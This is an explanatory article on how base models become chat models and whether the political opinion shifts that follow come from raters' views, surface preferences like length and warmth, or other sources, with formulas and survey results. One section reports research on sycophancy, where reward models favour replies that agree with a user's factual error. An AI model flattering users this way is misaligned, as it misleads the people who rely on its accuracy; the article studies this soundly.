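# Do Chat Models' Opinions Come from Rater Values or Rater Surface Biases?

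## How does a base model become a chat model, and where do raters come in?

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Its developer then trains it further to answer users as an assistant, which can also change the opinions it expresses. Part of this training usually uses the choices of raters, people who compare answers and mark the better one. Raters' political and moral views could pass into the model, and so could more trivial preferences, such as a liking for long and friendly answers.

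Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, illustrate the change with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" In their illustration the base model gives a neutral answer and the finished chat model gives one that supports immigration. The position an answer takes is its stance: support, neutral or oppose. (Support here means support for immigration, so a supportive answer to this particular question is "no".)

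A model can answer the same question differently each time, so its opinion is a set of probabilities, called an opinion distribution. In a hypothetical example, the base model supports immigration in 30% of its answers, stays neutral in 50% and opposes it in 20%, while the chat model's figures are 55%, 40% and 5%. The opinion shift is the difference between the two distributions, which here is a 25-point rise in support, a 10-point fall in neutrality and a 15-point fall in opposition. This shift could happen without anyone at the developer deciding that the model should favour immigration.

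### Pretraining

In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its makers released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first phase of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from crawled sources, including a large collection of academic PDFs. The text comes from whoever happened to write it, and raters play no part in the prediction task.

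A base model continues documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. After the immigration question, a base model might produce a letter to a newspaper, a forum quarrel or more survey questions. Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" to their questions to prompt base models to answer them. A base model's "opinion" on immigration therefore reflects which kinds of text tend to follow such a question.

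The distinction between base and chat models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in a later, 100-billion-token phase of base training. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. A recent base model may have absorbed a good deal of assistant-style prose, and perhaps some of the opinions in it, before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

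### Supervised fine-tuning

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts, pairs each with an example answer, and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. For the immigration question, the example answer might summarize economic and humanitarian arguments in a balanced way, or it might argue for one side. Either way, the model learns to imitate the whole answer, including any position it takes.

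Who writes the example answers has changed a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and compare model outputs for InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, while the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the family's general chat version, covers more than 2.1 million. About 302,000 of those prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Where the existing answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Ettinger and colleagues replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1. So a stance in an example answer may come from a contractor or from another company's chat model.

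### Preference optimisation

Recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, so preference optimisation trains the model on choices between answers. Suppose the SFT model produces two replies to the immigration question. Answer A is 200 words long. It opens by acknowledging that people care about the issue for many reasons, lists considerations in bullet points, and concludes that closing the border would do more harm than good. Answer B is two sentences long and recommends halting immigration until housing catches up. A rater picks A, which gives the developer a preference pair consisting of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

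The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts, but to limit costs they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. Users also act as raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reproduces a screen where ChatGPT asks a user to choose the better of two responses. Lodoen and Orchard presume that the choice helps train a future reward model.

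A reward model is a model trained on such choices to give any answer a score. It typically starts as a copy of the SFT model, with the final layer changed so that it outputs a single number. To connect scores with clicks, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. In the account of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends on the two rewards as follows:

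$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the rewards for the two answers. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is the constant 2.718...

The probability that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 88% if A scores two points higher, whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). If the rater chose A, this falls from 0.69 to 0.31 as A's lead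 grows from zero to one point. If 73 raters in 100 would choose A, the best-fitting lead is about one point. The 27 who would choose B affect the model only by making that lead smaller.

The developer then trains the SFT model itself to write answers that score well, by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by the reward. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

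Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ is its adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the collection $\mathcal{D}$ and the answers the model writes to them, so the first term is the average reward.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The distance between the two models is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average, over answers drawn from the model in training, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under that model than under the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The penalty is this distance multiplied by a positive number $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$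 lets a given difference in reward shift an opinion further. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring replies.

The starting model in this objective is normally the SFT model, so the penalty protects whatever stance SFT left behind, not the base model's stance. Raters do not judge the answers that the model writes during this step. In InstructGPT, the step used 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels, and the reward model scored every answer. The click on A can thus affect the model's answer to a question about abortion that no rater saw, through whatever feature of A the reward model picked up.

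Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the chat model without a separate reward model. For any reward, there is a known formula for the model that maximises the penalised objective. Inverting this formula lets one compute, from a trained model and its starting model, the reward that would make the trained model optimal. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it much more probable than it was at the start. The implied reward also contains a term that depends only on the prompt, but this is the same for A and B and cancels when one subtracts their scores. The developer can therefore put the implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the chat model directly on the pairs. For the immigration pair, training raises A's probability relative to B's, and it pushes harder while the implied rewards still rank B above A. According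 to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes training simpler and more stable. DPO doesn't make the data more informative, because it uses the same clicks.

Preference pairs can be made without human raters. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO on roughly 260,000 pairs, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes where they came from. In 125,000 of them, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected answer, with no judge involved. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from the output of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs cover longer conversations, also written by models. No human rater compared the answers in any of these groups. If preference optimisation on such data changes a model's opinion, raters'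 views can have contributed only indirectly, through the training of the models that wrote or judged the answers.

Many developers now add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct, as with a math problem. These checks don't score opinions on topics such as immigration policy. But the stage sometimes includes other tasks too. In Olmo 3, it also covers general chat, which a language model grades.

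### What one click records

Raters compare whole answers. Suppose answer A is more sympathetic to immigrants than answer B, and is also longer, warmer, better organized and more careful in its reasoning. One rater may choose A because they sympathize with immigrants. Another may want to close the border but choose A because B seems curt. A third may skim both and choose A because it looks like more work. All three choices are recorded the same way, with A chosen and B rejected for that prompt.

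The InstructGPT contractors also recorded other details about some answers, including whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. But the formula for training the reward model uses only which answer the rater preferred. A reward model that rewards sympathy for immigration and one that rewards bullet points can fit the immigration pair equally well. Only other pairs could distinguish them, such as pairs in which the long, tidy answer argues for closing the border. If most long answers in the data take the same side, even many pairs may not help much.

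Pairs made by models have the same problem. Ettinger and colleagues note that larger models write longer answers and that AI judges tend to pick the longer one, so for chat prompts they kept only pairs whose answers differ in length by at most 100 tokens. This removes much of the difference in length, but tone, format and content still vary together.

### The candidate causes

Ouyang and colleagues put a version of the question in 2022, under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" They named the contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, then themselves as authors of the instructions, and then the OpenAI customers whose prompts made up most of the data. For opinion shifts in particular, there are six candidates:

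- Rater values: the rater's own view on the issue leads to the choice of an answer that shares it. A wins because it defends immigration.
- Surface biases: the rater likes a feature such as length, format, tone or agreement, whatever position the answer takes. A wins because it is long and warm, and its stance comes along for the ride.
- Example answers: the SFT data already takes a position, or consistently declines to take one, and the model imitates it.
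- Instructions to raters: Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. A rater who follows such an instruction passes on the researchers' preference, which may or may not be the rater's own.
- Developers' written policies: Anthropic aims its post-training at the values in a public document it calls Claude's constitution, while also employing crowd workers for "preference selection". A policy of this kind can shape example answers or an AI judge's marking without any rater agreeing with it.
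- Tendencies inherited from pretraining: later training may simply bring out a stance that was common in the original text. The reward model is a possible carrier too. It is built from a language model, which is why Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, look for the source of its scores in the base model as well as in the raters' choices.

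These causes can affect one another. An instruction to reward humility can teach raters to prefer hedged answers. An example answer written by a model may express an opinion that raters rewarded when that model was trained. The same opinion then comes from raters' choices in the first model's training and from an example answer in the second's.

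## Which opinions shift between base and chat models?

*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier research as finding that models trained to follow instructions lean further left than their base models. Much of that research dates from 2022 and 2023, tested models that OpenAI has since replaced, and relied on multiple-choice questions, which poorly predict what a base model would write. Newer comparisons still find a shift, but much of it consists of chat models firmly taking positions that the base model already favoured slightly.

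### The OpinionQA survey

The best-known early comparison is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They built it from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked thousands of Americans, on subjects from guns to trust in science. Pew also collects demographic details, so Santurkar and colleagues could work out how each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons and widowed people, had answered. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

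Santurkar and colleagues listed the options by letter, measured the probability that the model's next token would be each letter, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. They left out the option of refusing and compared refusals separately. This is a rough way to measure a base model's opinions, because much of its probability can go to tokens other than the letters. The letters held at least 30% of the probability on average in every model, and far more in the tuned models.

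To compare a model with a group, they used the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other when moving all the probability by one option costs 1. A model that says "a fair amount" is then closer to people who say "a great deal" than a model that says "not at all". The similarity score is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_1(q), D_2(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

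where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_1(q)$ and $D_2(q)$ are the two distributions of answers to question $q$, $W$ is the distance between them, and $N$ is the number of options. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a hypothetical question about raising immigration has four options, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Liberals' answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across them, and a base model's split 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%. To turn the model's answers into the liberals', 12 points of probability must move from the second option to the first, 16 from the third to the second, and 12 from the fourth to the third. The total is 40 points, so the distance is 0.40 and the similarity is 1 − 0.40/3, or about 0.87. If conservatives are the mirror image of liberals, at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the distance is 0.60 and the similarity is 0.80.

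These are some of the real scores for four OpenAI models. The first, davinci, is the base version of GPT-3, and the other three were trained further with some kind of human feedback.

| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
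| Liberal minus very conservative | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.060 |

From davinci to text-davinci-003, similarity fell from 0.772 to 0.661 for very conservative respondents and from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals. The drop was about half as large for liberals, but the later model still moved away from both groups. Similarity also fell more for people earning under $30,000 (from 0.801 to 0.692) than for those earning $100,000 or more (from 0.777 to 0.708). The models' political lean varied by topic, and on religion text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives.

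Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported something similar in 2022, using test questions that language models had written. Santurkar and colleagues summarize that work as finding that the models expressed strong views associated with the political left on subjects such as gun rights. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes the same work as finding that human-feedback training gave models "stronger political views". Stronger views are not necessarily more left-wing, since a model's views can strengthen without the model changing sides on any issue.

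### Which models had which base

A more basic problem with comparing davinci and text-davinci-003 is that OpenAI did not build text-davinci-003 from davinci. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes how the models are related, based on OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 from davinci, but it made text-davinci-002 from a different base model, code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of code. It then improved text-davinci-002 to produce text-davinci-003, and only this last step used reinforcement learning with a reward model.

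The difference between the first and last columns of the table therefore combines the effects of a new base model, supervised training and reinforcement learning. OpinionQA didn't include code-davinci-002, so we can't tell how much of the lean was there before OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions.

Two columns can fairly be compared with their neighbours. The liberal advantage grew by 0.016 from davinci to text-davinci-001, and by 0.027 from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, a comparison that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. In a third comparison, between AI21's j1-grande and its instruction-tuned version, similarity to very conservative respondents fell from 0.805 to 0.778, while similarity to liberals barely changed, from 0.786 to 0.788. Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may itself have had some instruction tuning. The liberal advantage grew in all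 three comparisons, each time by at most half the headline difference.

Raters can influence a model even without reinforcement learning. The supervised method behind text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 used examples written by people and model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Raters' tastes could enter through those selected answers.

### Where base models appear to start

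Measuring how opinions shift between base and chat models requires knowing the base model's opinions, and multiple-choice tests measure those poorly. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. All the models showed a substantial bias linked to the letter A, which was especially strong in smaller models. Depending on the order of the two options in the question about sex, GPT-2 would seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

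When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over every order of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform. Uniform answers most resemble those of whichever group is most evenly divided, and this was enough to explain which groups the models seemed to represent. The researchers found this pattern both in the opinion surveys that earlier researchers had used and in census questions, where random answers are not surprising because the questions ask for personal facts, such as sex and health insurance, that a model doesn't have.

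The OpinionQA scores show signs of this. The model most similar to every ideological group, from very conservative to very liberal, was ada, a base model with 350 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of davinci. This is probably because ada spread its answers across the options, which keeps a model from being very far from any group, and not because it represented American opinion best. The finding that base models resemble moderates and people on low incomes is suspect for the same reason.

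The order and labels of the options also affect models' answers. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) reports that option order strongly affected the answers of two sizes of Llama 2. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to choose who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost completely reversed its apparent preferences, including whether to spare the young or the old, because under the new labels it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer.

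These faults don't account for the lean of chat models. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options shuffled and report that their results held. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic axis and a social one, and shuffled the options so that a model choosing by position would score in the centre. The larger instruction-tuned models still scored mostly in the left-libertarian quadrant. The evidence on chat models' opinions is therefore stronger than the evidence on base models' opinions.

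### When a model only becomes more decisive

In the hypothetical immigration question, the base model's favourite option was "strongly support", at 28%. Suppose that training makes the model put all its probability on that favourite. Its order of preference hasn't changed, but its scores have:

| | Base model (28/26/24/22) | Decisive model (100/0/0/0) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to liberals | 0.87 | 0.67 |
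| Similarity to conservatives | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The decisive model is less similar to both groups, but its similarity to liberals fell much less. The same pattern appears in OpinionQA, but here it arose without the model being taught any new positions.

text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, while human groups are never so unanimous. To find which groups' views the model's answers most resembled, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human distributions in the same way, giving each group's most common answer nearly all the probability. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. It expressed approval of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%, which exaggerates the views of a typical Democrat.

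A user who would have got "strongly support" from the base model about a quarter of the time now gets it every time from the chat model, which is an opinion shift by the definition used here. But the shift may not come from the raters' views on immigration, because any training that makes a model commit to an answer would amplify a slight lean in the base model.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked at the direction of a model's answers separately from their strength, using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive points in its training. They took 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated one, paired each version with 12 instructions, and sampled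 30 answers per pairing, for 2,160 answers per statement. Their score runs from −1, for a model that always opposes a policy, to 1, for one that always supports it.

The base model and the later versions leaned the same way on all eight policy areas, but the base model's answers were weaker and less consistent, with no statistically significant stance on two of the areas. The models generally favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. They opposed free-market economics and restrictions on migration, and took no strong stance on law and order.

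These results come from one model family, whose base training already included some instruction data. Still, Olmo is not the only base model with a lean. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tested a model on survey questions that a more liberal group and a more conservative group answer differently. The base model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the political questions. The test relied on the letter of the model's answer, a method with weaknesses, but 82% is far from what random answers would give.

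### Forced choices and free text

Users seldom give chatbots questionnaires, and *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) shows that models answer Political Compass items differently when they can reply in their own words. It recommends making claims about a model's politics in particular uses rather than in general.

In free text, chat models can appear more centrist than base models. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, and called access to abortion "a right, not a privilege". Its completions took sides, but not always the same side. The chat version described the Medicare for All proposal, and it called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and gave arguments for and against.

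Tam concludes that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forcing a choice. A model that would normally present both sides has to pick one when it can only agree or disagree, and it picks the progressive side more often. This is a good reason not to expect a chatbot that scores as left-wing to promote left-wing views unprompted, but a weaker reason to dismiss the scores. If a model consistently picks the progressive side even when the options are shuffled and the statements reworded, it has a tendency that its balanced answers hide, and a user who insists on a straight answer may well see it.

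The base model's results also need careful interpretation, since many documents that contain words like "Medicare for All would" are opinion pieces. In the same test, the base model wrote in the voice of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, when the prompt began with the foundation's name. The chat version has lost this tendency to write as anyone, which is a shift in its opinion distribution from support and opposition towards neutrality.

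Current chat models differ in how neutral they are. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined text that six of them wrote on 107 issues from the Swedish election. GPT's answers were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while Grok's were mostly supportive on 50 and DeepSeek's on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposition. Supportive answers agreed with the proposition as worded, and the propositions pointed in various political directions, so the support could come from a habit of going along with the prompt as much as from a political view.

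Refusals complicate matters further, because researchers often drop them. If a chat model declines to take sides in 80 answers out of 100 and supports immigration in the other 20, dropping the refusals makes it appear to support immigration 100% of the time. Oh and Demberg's first test excluded about 20% of the model's responses as invalid, though they note that a reply such as "I cannot choose between the two cases" is, in principle, a good one. The problem is different in OpinionQA, where tuned models given lettered options refused as little as 1–2% of the time, even though their developers had encouraged them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

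### Whose views gain across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Ryan and colleagues used surveys from many countries to study how the same training affects a model's similarity to opinion elsewhere. They kept the 245 questions that people in all seven of their chosen countries had answered, and measured how far each model's probabilities overlapped with each country's answers. Their nine models included two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four chat models built on them, which avoids the uncertainty about which OpenAI models were built on which.

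The chat models moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. For Llama 2, the United States' advantage in similarity rose from 0.3% to 4.5% over Jordan, from 1.4% to 3.1% over China, and from −2.5% to 3.5% over Nigeria. Similarity to Germany, Australia and Brazil changed about as much as similarity to the United States. The effects are small but consistent across the models, and suggest a shift towards a broadly Western outlook more than a specifically American one.

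Here too, it is unclear what opinions the base models started with. All of them were closer to Nigeria than to the United States, though Nigerians probably didn't write more of the training text than Americans did. Perhaps Nigerian respondents were more evenly divided on these questions, which would bring them closer to a model that spreads its probability across the answers.

### Why suspicion fell on the raters

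The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. Santurkar and colleagues noted that this was consistent with the makeup of the contractors who had rated answers for InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had a college degree. Almost none of the contractors were over 65, and people over 65 were among the groups the models represented worst. A natural conclusion was that the raters had passed on their opinions.

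In 2023 a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory*, argued that OpenAI itself had implicitly or explicitly chosen the outlook of "a West-coast American liberal". The match between model and respondents fits this account equally well, since it would not be surprising if the company's own staff were also liberal and well educated.

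A model could also pick up a liberal lean from its training text, without any rater expressing a preference. Ceron and colleagues estimate that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data and by about 6 to 1 in its SFT data.

The evidence about age is weaker than it looks. People over 65 scored low on similarity to all nine models, including base models trained without raters, so the shortage of older contractors can't explain the pattern. Santurkar and colleagues also note that OpenAI has not published the data behind its production models or revealed who rated it, so the InstructGPT contractors are only a stand-in for the people who may have shaped text-davinci-003.

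Ryan and colleagues' chat models strengthen the case against relying on a match. Of the four, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. The other three learned from GPT-4's judgements of answers, and they also shifted towards American opinion. Human raters could have influenced those judgements only through GPT-4's training.

One of the three, Starling, came with a public reward model, so Ryan and colleagues could check whether the reward model's opinions had reached the chat model. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filled in the answers with 181 countries, and had the reward model score them. Its ranking of countries closely matched that of American adults in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. The Starling chat model, which was trained with this reward model, did not share the ranking. Its preferences among countries stayed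 close to those of its base model, Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these probably never came up during preference training, so the training did not transfer the reward model's opinions about countries.

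## What separates a shift caused by rater values from one caused by surface biases?

A resemblance between a model's opinions and its raters' can't show whether or how the raters caused a shift. A causal claim is about what would have happened if the raters had been different, and it has to specify how they differ.

### Two imaginary reruns

Suppose a developer could repeat a chat model's preference training with the same starting model, prompts and pairs of answers, and change only the raters. In one rerun, the new raters hold different views on immigration but have the same tastes in length, tone and format. If the model's opinion on immigration differs from the first run, rater values helped cause the original shift. In another rerun, the raters keep their views but lose their taste for warm answers. If the opinion differs from the first run, a surface bias helped cause the shift. Both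 reruns may change the opinion. If it stays the same when the developer changes views and tastes together, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the example answers.

How much of a shift we attribute to values also depends on which different views we assume the new raters hold. Replacing supporters of immigration with equally firm opponents changes the result about twice as much as replacing them with people who don't mind which side an answer takes. The calculations below use indifferent raters because they are the more natural baseline.

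The same reasoning applies to a single choice by a rater. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, cites a hiring discrimination case in which a US court's test was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same. For a rater, the test is whether they would still have picked the answer if it had argued for closing the border, at the same length and in the same tone. If their choice would have changed, statisticians call that change the direct effect of stance. An indirect effect passes through something in between, such as an applicant's qualifications or, here, the warmth that tends to accompany one stance.

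### How a reward moves an opinion

If training maximises the penalised objective perfectly, the trained model is

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. $\lambda$ is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. At $\lambda = 1$, if one answer scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.72.

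Leave neutral answers aside, and let $v$ be 1 for an answer that supports immigration and 0 for one that opposes it. The average of $v$ is then the proportion of answers that support immigration. After training, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[v] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[v\,e^{\lambda r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]}$$

where the averages on the right are over the starting model's answers. When $\lambda$ is small, $e^{\lambda r}$ is close to $1 + \lambda r$. Substituting this, and dropping terms in $\lambda^2$ and higher powers, gives the change in the average:

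$$\Delta\mathbb{E}[v] \;\approx\; \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[vr] - \mathbb{E}[v]\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big) = \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(v, r)$$

The covariance is positive if answers that support immigration tend to score higher than the others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves an exact version for any $\lambda$, where the change is $\mathrm{Cov}(v, e^{\lambda r})$ divided by $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$. The exact version matters when training optimizes strongly for the score, because a few answers with extremely high scores can then outweigh the rest and even reverse the shift.

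Now suppose the reward has two parts, $r = a\,v + b\,s$, where $s$ is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a cool one. The weight $a$ is what an answer earns for supporting immigration, and $b$ is what it earns for warmth. The covariance then splits in two:

$$\Delta\mathbb{E}[v] \;\approx\; \underbrace{\lambda\, a\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}_{\text{value route}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda\, b\,\mathrm{Cov}(v, s)}_{\text{style route}}$$

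Rater values can shift a model's opinions only if the reward favors a stance and the starting model takes both stances some of the time. If the model always opposes immigration, its answers don't vary in stance, so rewarding one stance can't change how often the model takes it.

In the style route, rewarding warmth shifts a model's opinion only if the starting model tends to be warmer when it takes one side. This is bundling, a change of opinion that comes along with a rewarded trait. Raters can supply the taste for warmth, but the link between warmth and stance comes from the model's earlier training. For example, if the starting model is warmer when it opposes immigration, rewarding warmth makes it more opposed. The same raters could therefore push two base models in opposite directions on immigration, even if they don't care about the issue.

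Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of a shift, using sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user seems to believe. They gave a model factual questions that included a user's wrong answer, and had it write 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they sampled several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the error rose on those questions and fell on the others. The experiment supports the formula's prediction about direction, though it used selection among replies instead of training, and facts instead of political opinions.

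### A worked example with warm answers

Call support for immigration stance A and opposition to it stance B. The starting model takes each stance half the time. It is warm in 70% of its stance-A answers and 50% of its stance-B answers, and $\lambda$ is 1. Consider two possible rewards:

- A style reward gives one point for warmth and nothing for stance ($a = 0$, $b = 1$).
- A value reward gives about 0.17 points for stance A and nothing for warmth ($a \approx 0.17$, $b = 0$).

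| | Starting model | Style reward | Value reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance A, warm | 35.0% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Stance A, cool | 15.0% | 7.4% | 16.3% |
| Stance B, warm | 25.0% | 33.5% | 22.9% |
| Stance B, cool | 25.0% | 12.3% | 22.9% |
| **All stance A** | **50.0%** | **54.2%** | **54.2%** |
| Stance A among warm answers | 58.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Stance A among cool answers | 37.5% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

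The percentages in the second column come from multiplying the two warm rows by 2.72, leaving the cool rows unchanged, and dividing each of the four numbers by their total, 2.03. Stance A ends up at 54.2%. The approximate formula gives 55%, because the covariance between stance and warmth is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.05.

A survey that recorded only stance would find the same 4.2-point shift under both rewards, but the causes and remedies differ. Replacing the raters with people who are indifferent to immigration would remove the shift under the value reward but would not change it under the style reward.

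The example also shows that even a small preference for a stance can matter. A reward of 0.17 points for stance A shifts the model's stance as much as a full point for warmth, because it acts on stance directly. The reward for warmth affects stance only because answers on one side are warm 20 percentage points more often than answers on the other.

### Comparing answers of the same style

The last two rows of the table show how the two causes differ. Under the style reward, every warm answer gains by the same factor, whichever side it takes, so stance A remains 58.3% of the warm answers. Under the value reward, stance A rises from 58.3% to 62.4% of the warm answers and from 37.5% to 41.6% of the cool ones. We can therefore distinguish the causes by comparing the model's stances before and after training among answers of the same style. If the shift disappears, style can account for it, but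 if it remains, the reward favoured the stance itself or something else correlated with it.

Overall warmth also helps distinguish the two causes, because it rises from 60% to 80.3% under the style reward but only to 60.8% under the value reward. If a model's opinion has moved but its tone has barely changed, warmth is unlikely to explain the shift.

A researcher with access to the reward model can look for the same difference in its scores by rewriting an answer to take the other side and scoring both versions. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows why averaging the scores of existing answers is unreliable. If the negative answers in a collection also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos will appear to penalise negativity. Rewriting has a similar problem, since a language model asked to change only a text's sentiment may also correct its spelling.

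One solution is to rewrite the answer twice. A researcher would have a language model turn a pro-immigration answer into an anti-immigration one, then turn the result back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Both rewrites have had their typos fixed, so those fixes don't affect the comparison. This works if the accidental changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the stance. The first condition is doubtful for political stances. If the rewriting model writes more warmly when it defends immigration, it will add warmth in one direction and remove it in the other, and the difference in scores will mix the effect of warmth with the effect of stance.

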